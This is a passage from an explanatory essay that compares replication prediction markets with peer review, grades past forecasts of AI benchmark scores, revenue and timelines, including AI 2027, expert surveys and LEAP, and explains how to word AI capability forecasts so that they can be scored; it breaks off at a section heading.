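*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) comes closer to comparing reviewers with a market. Preprints are papers that authors release before peer review. The experienced participants were mostly doctoral students and early-career researchers, a group that editors often recruit as reviewers. The beginners were American undergraduates.

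Participants in small groups each read a paper and privately estimated the chance that its main claim would replicate. They then saw their group's estimates and reasons, discussed them and privately estimated again. The researchers combined these new estimates. Another team ran a survey and a prediction market on the same claims. The market opened at prices based on each claim's p-value, where a lower value means stronger evidence of a real effect.

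Replicators obtained 29 reliable results, of which 19 were successes.

| Forecast | Share of outcomes right |
|---|---|
| Always predicting success | 66% |
| Groups of experienced participants, after discussion | 64% |
| Groups of beginners, after discussion | 66% |
| Final market price | 69% |
| Average survey answer | 72% |
| Opening market price, based on p-values | 76% |

None of these methods did much better than predicting success every time. Each claim accounts for about 3.4 percentage points, so the market got one more claim right than that rule did, and the p-values got two more right than the market. The probabilities are a little more informative. Correlations with the outcomes were 0.41 for the market forecasts and 0.49 for the survey forecasts. The discussion groups' correlations, 0.25 and 0.18, were too small to distinguish from zero.

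Experience in judging research didn't clearly improve accuracy. After discussion, individual experienced participants were right about 61% of claims and individual beginners about 69%, but the average size of their errors did not clearly differ. The experienced participants were not specialists in the preprints' subjects, which ranged from humour during the Italian lockdown to deaths among older Mexicans. A journal would try to find reviewers who knew more about each topic.

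### The SCORE programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a much larger effort called SCORE, which began in 2019 and published its main results in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 claims (55%) replicated. By paper, the rate was 49% of 164, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The replications found effects less than half as large as the original ones.

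Two teams forecast how likely 3,000 papers were to replicate. One used surveys and markets, and the other used the same kind of structured discussion as the COVID-19 study. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability* compares them on 37 replications. The markets were right on 73% of these and the discussion groups on 68%, a difference of roughly two papers. They tied on discrimination, each with a 76% chance of ranking a paper that replicated above one that didn't. Discussion did about as well as trading, and it also produced written reasons that an author or editor could use.

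SCORE also tested three automated systems. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found that the systems could not tell claims that replicated from those that didn't. That result may already be out of date. The Center for Open Science has since run a public contest in which teams build models to predict which claims will replicate. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, no model beat a Brier score of 0.25 in the first round, but nearly all did in the second, and the best did as well as or better than earlier attempts to predict the same claims. The typical model was right only 63% of the time.

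### Would a simple statistic do as well?

A reader who knew only the p-values could have predicted replication as well as the market did in the pooled data. Gordon and colleagues divided the 103 findings at a p-value of 0.005, a threshold that other researchers had proposed. About 74% of the findings at or below it replicated, compared with 28% of those above it.

| | Replicated | Failed |
|---|---|---|
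| p-value of 0.005 or less | 34 | 12 |
| p-value above 0.005 | 16 | 41 |

Predicting success for the first row and failure for the second would have been right 75 times out of 103, as often as the market. In the COVID-19 study, the starting prices, which were based on p-values, were slightly more accurate than the prices after people had traded. The study also cites an experiment in which laypeople predicted 59% of replications correctly from short descriptions, and 67% when they also saw a measure of the strength of the evidence.

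The traders may still have contributed something. Market prices correlated more strongly with outcomes than the two p-value groups did (0.58 against 0.46), partly because a price can take many values and the p-value rule allows only two. But the comparison shows that beating 50% is too easy a test. Much of the market's success could come from traders noticing weak p-values, which a journal could check without a market or a reviewer.

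Reviewers and editors also had those p-values, and they published the weak findings anyway. But an editor may reasonably publish a surprising result that might be wrong if it seems important enough to test. Dreber and colleagues used market prices to infer how likely each hypothesis was to be true before anyone tested it, and the median was 9%. They suggest that leading psychology journals favour surprising findings. After the first positive result, the median rose to 56%.

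### Why this is not a direct contest

Replication studies can't show how well peer review works, because nearly all of them start with papers that reviewers had already accepted. Suppose a journal receives 400 papers, of which 120 would replicate. It accepts 100, of which 49 would replicate, about the rate in the pooled data. Of the 300 rejected papers, 71 would replicate, or 24%. Accepted papers would then be about twice as likely to replicate as rejected ones, but someone who saw only the accepted papers would find that about half replicated and couldn't tell that review had helped.

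Journals also expect reviewers to judge originality, importance and clarity, and nobody asked them for the probability that a result would replicate. The traders only had to forecast the result of a specific test, and they could read the replication plan and learn how likely the new study was to detect a real effect. Many of the papers were several years old by then, so the traders may also have known about later work.

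The traders were mostly researchers. A market of psychologists forecasting psychology experiments combines peers' judgments, so its success is evidence that peers know something useful. The market differs from peer review in collecting probabilities from dozens of people, rather than a verdict from two or three, and in paying them for accuracy.

Peer review may improve papers as well as select them, and forecasts of replication don't measure that improvement. The COVID-19 study cites a comparison of preprints with their published versions that found small benefits, such as larger samples, better statistics and more cautious claims. SCORE's replicators relied on reviewers to check their plans in advance, so peer review helped produce the outcomes used to judge the forecasts.

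Checking a paper's data and calculations can reveal some faults without a forecast or a new experiment. SCORE looked for the data behind 600 papers and found it for only 24%. When analysts repeated the original calculations for 143 papers, they got precisely the published result for 54%, and for 77% of those that had shared both data and code. A reviewer with time and access to the data could detect such discrepancies before publication, while a prediction market would at best lower the price of a contract on the finding.

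### Thicke's case against markets for science

Markets can only help with claims that somebody will eventually test. The philosopher Michael Thicke makes this point in *Prediction Markets for Science* (2017), a reply to people who hope that markets could correct biases in peer review. He argues that markets work best on questions that resolve soon, while scientific questions often take much longer. A market also needs a question with a definite answer, and the price may mislead people who treat it as the answer to a broader question.

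Traders can't easily bet on whether a theory of memory is true, but they can bet on whether one experiment will replicate by December. Suppose they are certain the effect is real, but the replication is so small that it has only a 50% chance of detecting the effect. A contract that pays $1 if the experiment replicates should then cost about 50 cents, which a casual reader could mistake for serious doubt about the theory.

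Replication markets avoid much of this problem. They typically stay open for about two weeks and use a fixed criterion, and traders are told the replication's statistical power. Their success doesn't refute Thicke, because they use the kind of question that suits markets best. Forecasts have been less accurate on broader questions. In a project described in the COVID-19 study, experts forecast 22 tests of whether established theories would apply in new settings, and both the market and the survey were right only half the time.

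Dreber and colleagues suggest reducing the cost of replication by opening markets on many studies and replicating a random selection after trading ends. Traders would have to take every study seriously because any of them might determine their payment. SCORE similarly collected forecasts on 3,000 papers and replicated a small fraction of them. This helps when replications are expensive, but not when the first possible test is decades away.

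### Answering for reasons or for results

Forecasters who expect peer review must be able to defend their reasoning, while those who expect a score need only be right. Psychologists call these process accountability and outcome accountability. Earlier researchers had warned that outcome accountability tends to make judgment worse.

In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. All the groups that were held accountable forecast better than the group that was not. Accountability for accuracy helped more than accountability for reasoning, and its advantage grew over time.

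People held accountable for their reasoning shared their knowledge more usefully, and their explanations helped readers forecast more accurately. People held accountable for both reasoning and results made better forecasts than those accountable only for reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for results.

This experiment is the best evidence here for combining review with scoring, because random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had better forecasters. But its questions resolved within months, and the advantage of outcome accountability may be smaller when outcomes take longer. Judging whether someone has reasoned well is also different from having a specialist check their data and calculations.

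### What a fair test would need

A fair comparison would give the same papers or forecasts, which no reviewer had yet seen, to ordinary reviewers, a scored poll and a market, and ask each for the probability of the same outcome. Reviewers could still write their usual reports. Each group would need similar amounts of time and money, since fifty traders should know more between them than three reviewers, however their views are collected. Comparing all three with a forecast based on p-values alone would show how much human judgment adds.

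The organiser would then test a random sample of all the work, including what the reviewers had rejected, and compare Brier scores. The organiser could give only some reviewers their scores, to see whether reviewers learn from them. Planting known errors in some manuscripts would measure how well reviewers catch errors, which a forecast can't capture.

If scores varied as much as in the earlier example of two forecasters, such a test would need about 440 independent replications to detect a difference of 0.02 between methods. SCORE replicated 274 claims from 164 papers, but it compared its two human methods on only 37 replications. A sample of that size would be likely to detect only a difference of about 0.07 or more, which is larger than the pooled replication markets' entire advantage over always forecasting 50%.

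## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Most forecasts of AI progress that can now be checked were too low, especially for benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and company revenue. But forecasters overestimated some things, including progress on one well-known coding benchmark and, by a wide margin, public concern about AI.

A numerical forecast can be wrong in direction, size and stated confidence. Suppose a forecaster expects a benchmark score of 40% and is 80% sure it will fall between 30% and 50%, but the actual score is 55%. The forecast was 15 points too low, and the score fell outside a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. Many published records give only the central forecast, so readers cannot test the forecaster's confidence.

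### Benchmark scores

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. The institute chose the questions and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on those questions.

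Four outcomes concerned what AI systems could do. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
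| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' predictions were further from the actual results on all four questions. But the same advances in language models drove all four results, so the questions are correlated and provide much less evidence than four independent ones would.

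Forecasts made two years later by people who followed AI closely were more accurate. In December 2024, AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, opened a survey on what would happen in AI by the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Most had heard of it through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior and unusually bullish about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

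| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Best score after OpenAI's o3 model | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | no new score | 62% | 82% |
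| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | no new score | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, 13 and 20 points too low on two others, and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. That is a good record for a year in which most of the scores rose by at least 25 points.

Some participants had an easier task than others, however. OpenAI announced o3 about a week after Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, sent in her answers, and AI Digest updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened. Someone who started from 24% on FrontierMath had a much smaller increase to predict than someone who started from 2%. Cotra, who came third overall, reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

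The results have weaknesses too. The RE-Bench figure comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks stronger models might have scored higher. AI Digest picked topics that bear on whether AI will soon automate AI research, which is the central idea of a scenario called AI 2027. The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, helped write Epoch AI's analysis.

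Participants' written reasons suggest why their Cybench forecasts were so inaccurate. Some cited the benchmark's difficulty and didn't extrapolate from its past scores. Many also expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model that does well at hacking contests would attract scrutiny.

The forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that companies were tuning their models for this benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Both arguments sound plausible, but the score reached only 80.9%. AI 2027 also predicted too high a score, 85% by mid-2025, when the best was 74.5%. Faulty problems in the benchmark might have held scores down, though Epoch AI thought at the time that there were too few of them to have that effect.

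The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel, LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered in August and September 2025. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists, and the largest group, 97 people, worked on policy at think tanks.

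Few of the panel's questions have formally resolved, but models have already exceeded some of its forecasts for the end of 2026. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* therefore treats 33% as the lowest possible answer to the 2026 question.

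The score rests on only 15 problems, so the apparent five years of progress in a few weeks could partly reflect luck. A reader pointed out in a comment below the institute's post that GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The leading models before it had solved one each, and three different ones between them. With 15 problems, luck alone typically moves a score by about 12 percentage points. The forecast was too low, since the question resolves on the score itself, but it is harder to say how much the panel had misjudged the models' underlying ability.

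In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares many people's forecasts with events, including forecasts he made as a member of the panel. He puts the LiveCodeBench Pro score at 53% by the end of 2025, higher than the institute's 33%. The two figures may come from different sets of problems, because the benchmark's problems change from quarter to quarter and Todd doesn't name the set. The institute's figure is better documented, since the institute names the model and the problem set, which is from the third quarter of 2025. Both figures are more than double the median expert's forecast.

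Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, but Epoch AI corrected many of the problems between those dates, so the two scores may not be from quite the same test.

The panel also forecast the time horizon that METR, a research organisation, measures. This is the length of software task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes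 on 8 May, while the survey was still open. This exceeded the public's median and was slightly below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

A count of misses taken before the year ends will lean towards underestimates. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low as soon as a model passes it, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. This affects several of Todd's comparisons, because he published in October 2026. It doesn't affect AI Digest's survey, because all of its questions ran to the end of 2025. The survey's errors on benchmarks were smaller and went both ways.

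### Revenue and effects on the world

Forecasters were further out on revenue than on most benchmarks. The figures here are annualised, meaning one month's revenue times twelve.

| Forecaster | Companies | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| AI 2027 | The leading company | $18 billion by end of 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
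| AI 2027 | The leading company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic alone) |
| LEAP superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest miss was partly due to a low starting figure in the question. AI Digest gave participants a figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been nearly $22 billion, which closes about 40% of the gap between the forecast and the actual revenue. The rest of the gap came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose to almost five times its level a year earlier.

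Cotra made the same mistake, with a forecast of $17 billion. She then predicted $110 billion for December 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic together had already reached $100 billion by July. Todd may have overcorrected. He forecast $225 billion for the end of 2026 and now thinks that may be too high.

AI Digest also asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A question on persuasion lapsed when OpenAI dropped that category. The median answers have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to judge forecasters' accuracy. OpenAI defines these ratings and decides when a model meets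 them, so participants had to predict the company's decisions as well as its technology. Epoch AI thinks the 30% was low mainly because people doubted that models could give real help to non-experts.

By contrast, participants overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, up from about 0.4%. Epoch AI puts the result at 0.625%, and Cotra cites 1% for December alone. The result depends on which months are averaged, but the forecast was at least double both figures. Some participants with the highest forecasts had expected job losses to alarm people.

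Forecasters modestly underestimated how much AI would be used at work. According to Todd, most LEAP panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. He adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect yet on employment or economic output. Forecasters underestimated revenue, a measure of how much customers value AI, by more than they underestimated most test scores. These results don't support the conclusion that people underestimate how fast AI improves and overestimate how much it matters.

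### AI 2027 by its authors' own grading

AI 2027 is a detailed story, published in April 2025, of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. It gives dates and numbers but no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Its authors instead compared the pace of real progress with the pace in the story. For example, if a quantity rises by some amount in 12 months in the story but takes 18 months to do so in reality, real progress is at 67% of the story's pace.

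By this measure, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. The figure depends on the averaging method. Counting all 15 numerical predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. To get 65%, the project averaged within each category first, because it considers computing power less informative than what AI systems can do. It chose this method after seeing the results, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but the choice made its own predictions look less accurate.

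The parts of the story did very differently:

- SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.5 points by mid-2025, when the story had it rising by 13.
- OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the story. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, four months late.
- METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the authors' forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.
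- AI sped up AI research by much less than predicted.

The forecast of research speed missed partly because its starting estimate was too high. After the forecast was published, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project says it overestimated how much AI tools helped in early 2025, and that its estimate for late 2025 is about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year. A co-author makes the same point in replying to a review in the newsletter Second Thoughts, and adds that valuations have since roughly caught up. Todd, citing a later update from the group, puts the overall pace of progress at 70–90% of what was forecast.

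The authors also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. They admit that some were easy, such as a long passage about how companies train chatbots that was already true when they wrote it. Grading others took a lot of judgment. AI 2027 predicted that AI systems in 2025 would work "more like employees", and the authors call that passage fairly accurate. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small independent website AI Forecast Ledger, counts as a miss OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The two predictions are similar enough that the different grades may reflect the graders more than the forecasts.

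### Company leaders

In Todd's comparison, the leaders of AI companies made the most accurate forecasts. They were the main group to overestimate progress, though he thinks only slightly. His rule of thumb is that anything they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The ledger appears to directly contradict this. Of its five predictions settled by September 2026, four were wrong, all because the forecaster expected too much. Three of the four came from company leaders: Altman's claim about agents, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's much older claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

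Much of this disagreement comes from how predictions are graded. If a leader says something will happen within six months and it takes 15, the prediction counts as a miss in the ledger but as nearly right under Todd's rule. Todd's tolerance is generous, since an event that takes 18 months has taken three times as long as predicted. Forecasters who expect slow progress also get no such allowance when a result comes early. However, the ledger covers "the loudest public predictions", and bold claims get attention, so its sample probably makes leaders look worse than they are.

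Both graders chose which statements to include after many of the outcomes were known. Todd also graded himself, and he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether AI has outpaced expectations. But he is frank about his errors, most of which were in the same direction as everyone else's.

Anthropic's prediction of what it calls powerful AI by early 2027, the boldest by a leading company, had not yet reached its deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%, using a more precise definition of its own. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls for clearer wording and for earlier predictions that people could check before 2027.

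### Dates given by AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times about when machines will reach various abilities, in 2016 and every year from 2022 to 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

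Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Later respondents evidently expected faster progress than earlier ones did, but it is too early to know who is right.

These forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later. If machines reach this level in, say, 2050, the same researchers' forecasts will have been eight years too early or 48 years too late, depending on the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists about AI are overrepresented in the sample.

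AI may already have reached one milestone decades early. Todd reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of these problems in September 2026. In November, according to Inc. Russia, a mathematician at Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude, the company's model. The proof has over 17 million lines, in a language that lets a computer check each step. By 27 November it had passed a series of technical checks by an independent specialist, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had not recognised it.

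If either result stands, the median date was about 28 years too late. An error that large doesn't by itself show overconfidence, because a median of 2054 is compatible with a fair chance of success in the 2020s. Judging the researchers' confidence would require knowing what probability they gave to 2026 or earlier. Todd did give a probability, 7% for a solution by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off".

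In the first survey, in 2016, 352 researchers made forecasts for 32 AI milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written a year after ChatGPT's release, compared those forecasts with events and concluded that they were about right overall. By then AI could write school essays but couldn't fold laundry or master the game Angry Birds. Forecasts for such different tasks can be right on average even when forecasters misjudge which tasks will be hard.

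### Were forecasters too sure of themselves?

The best evidence on forecasters' stated confidence is old. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, with prize money and questions that asked for full probability distributions rather than just a best guess. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023, nearly all of them before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

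Prieto checked calibration much as Cooke's classical model does, by finding where each result fell within the forecast distribution. If forecasts are well calibrated, a tenth of results should fall below the 10th percentile and half below the median. Prieto found no departure from this pattern across all the questions combined. But the forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, and these errors cancelled out in the combined results.

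More results fell below the forecasters' 10th percentile than between their 10th percentile and their median. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only a fifth of the results below the median would have been that low, so the forecasters were much too sure that progress would not fall far short of their medians. About 70% of the forecasts still beat a uniform distribution over the possible answers.

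The more recent records provide less evidence about confidence. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the mathematics olympiad is the most striking number, but it concerns a single event, and the low probabilities on the other three benchmarks have the same cause. Todd counts three of his five LEAP forecasts as within his stated ranges and the other two as underestimating the pace of progress.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors that probably apply to other people. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often settled halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. That was reasonable for a best guess, but a forecaster torn between two trends should also state a range wide enough to include both. He also treated equal gains in percentage points on a benchmark as equal progress. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent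 rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. A forecaster who misses this will expect low scores to stay low for too long.

### Did general forecasting skill carry over to AI?

Across all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants, which could easily be luck. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so skill or knowledge mattered a good deal.

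Individual forecasters of both kinds did no better than a formula that assumes no change or one that continues the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula. Many of the questions were easy for the formulas because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so the formulas' overall success doesn't show that continuing the trend would have predicted the four AI outcomes.

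The experts may have been more accurate than superforecasters on AI partly because they expected faster progress, and not only because they knew more. They also expected faster progress on climate technology, and that made them less accurate than superforecasters there.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
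| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

People who work on a technology may tend to expect a lot from it. This optimism would have made experts' forecasts more accurate for AI in these years and less accurate for hydrogen, regardless of what they knew. Separating the effect of knowledge from that of optimism would require AI questions on which progress turned out to be slow. SWE-bench Verified was such a case in AI Digest's survey. People in the survey who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

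Superforecasters have also come to expect more from AI. Todd says that they and the general public underestimated progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026, which fits the 2022 results. Yet by spring 2026, the superforecasters on LEAP expected slightly faster progress than the experts did. Their median forecast for when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they raised their estimate of AI's effect on society, measured on a ten-point scale, by about twice as much as the experts did.

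This suggests that general forecasting skill includes a readiness to revise, which helped little in 2022 and more once results began to arrive. Alternatively, superforecasters may have been further behind and so had more to correct. The rankings from AI Digest's survey aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster with a strong general record, came 14th of 421, and Cotra, who specialises in AI, came third, but Epoch AI picked out both because they were well known.

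## How should a forecast of AI capabilities be written so that it can be scored?

Like the 1951 intelligence estimate on Yugoslavia, the claim that "AI will soon do the work of a software engineer" lets readers agree while expecting quite different things. One may picture AI fixing small bugs next year, and another may picture it doing an engineer's entire job ten years from now. To make the claim scorable, a forecaster has to give a probability for a question that a stranger could resolve. The table shows one version, based on the time horizons that METR measures.

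| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Measure | The length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time |
| Threshold | 8 hours or more of a skilled person's time |
| Date | Public release by 31 December 2028, with a result by 31 March 2029 |
| Source | METR's results page, as it stands on 30 April 2029 |
| Tools and spending | METR's usual set-up, no picking the best of several attempts, and no more spending than people would cost |
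| Who decides | A named person with no forecast on the question |
| If METR withdraws the measure | METR's next set of tasks, if the judge finds it comparable; otherwise void |

This question is narrower than the original claim. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are tidy and self-contained, closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do than to an experienced engineer's job, so a "yes" wouldn't show that AI can replace engineers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that prediction-market traders have coined a word for people who lose an otherwise shrewd bet on a technicality. A forecaster can reduce this problem by writing several questions about the same claim, including one on how many engineers companies employ.

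### Measure and threshold

Scores on a benchmark can stop rising because the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of those 138. One test failed any solution that didn't use a particular function name, which the problem description never mentioned.

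If no honest solution could pass those 82, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was 88% for the end of 2025, so many participants were in effect predicting that models would pass broken tests. GPT-5.2 did solve 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found signs that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training.

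Forecasters can also overlook a known limit. Epoch AI used figures in the survey to calculate that the maximum average score on RE-Bench was about 1.82, yet some participants forecast higher scores. A question writer should state the highest possible score and set the threshold well below it.

The threshold also has to allow for measurement error. METR (2026) estimates that its choice of tasks alone often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available ones. Whether its horizon exceeds ten hours therefore depends on METR's choice of tasks as well as on the model.

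Long horizons are the hardest to measure. METR has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and calls values above 16 hours unreliable. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. The example question has the same problem. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon, and at that ratio an 80% horizon of 8 hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 80 hours. The question will work only if METR adds much longer tasks, so its last row matters a great deal.

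### Source, version and date

The starting figure and the result should come from the same source. AI Digest told participants that the best score on Cybench was 35%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) acknowledge in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they hadn't known the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. That may explain part of the 20-point miss on this benchmark. On FrontierMath, participants started from OpenAI's figure of about 25% for o3, but the result came from Epoch AI, whose best score for o3 was about 18.7%.

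The question should also specify the benchmark version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the company found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it corrected 135 problems and removed another 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. A forecast of a particular score could therefore turn from wrong to right without any new model. Epoch AI kept the old version available, which helps anyone whose question specified it.

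A trader in Manifold's play-money market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* asked early on what would happen if the benchmark changed. The reply was that the original version would count, or a best guess if nobody could get scores on it.

A late revision to a benchmark score can reverse the answer to a forecasting question. Epoch AI first gave 66.3% as the best OSWorld score for 2025, then changed it to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. Computer science students had scored 72.4%, so the answer to a question on whether AI would match them would have changed from "no" to "yes".

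A correction to a source can change the answer to a forecasting question after it closes. akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, recorded METR's first horizon figure for Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 as 14.5 hours. On 3 March, METR fixed a mistake in its statistical model and lowered the figure to 11 hours 59 minutes. If a question had asked whether METR would report a horizon of at least 12 hours by the end of February, the answer would have been "yes" at the deadline, but the correction a few days later would have changed it to "no". To prevent such disputes, the question writer can set one day for reading the source, some weeks after the deadline, and ignore any later correction.

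A forecast needs separate deadlines for a model's release and its measurement, because a question that relies on METR's results page is partly a forecast of what METR will have time to test. METR typically takes at least one to two weeks to test a model, and it skips some models. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to the page in May 2026, it had no result for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

### Tools and spending

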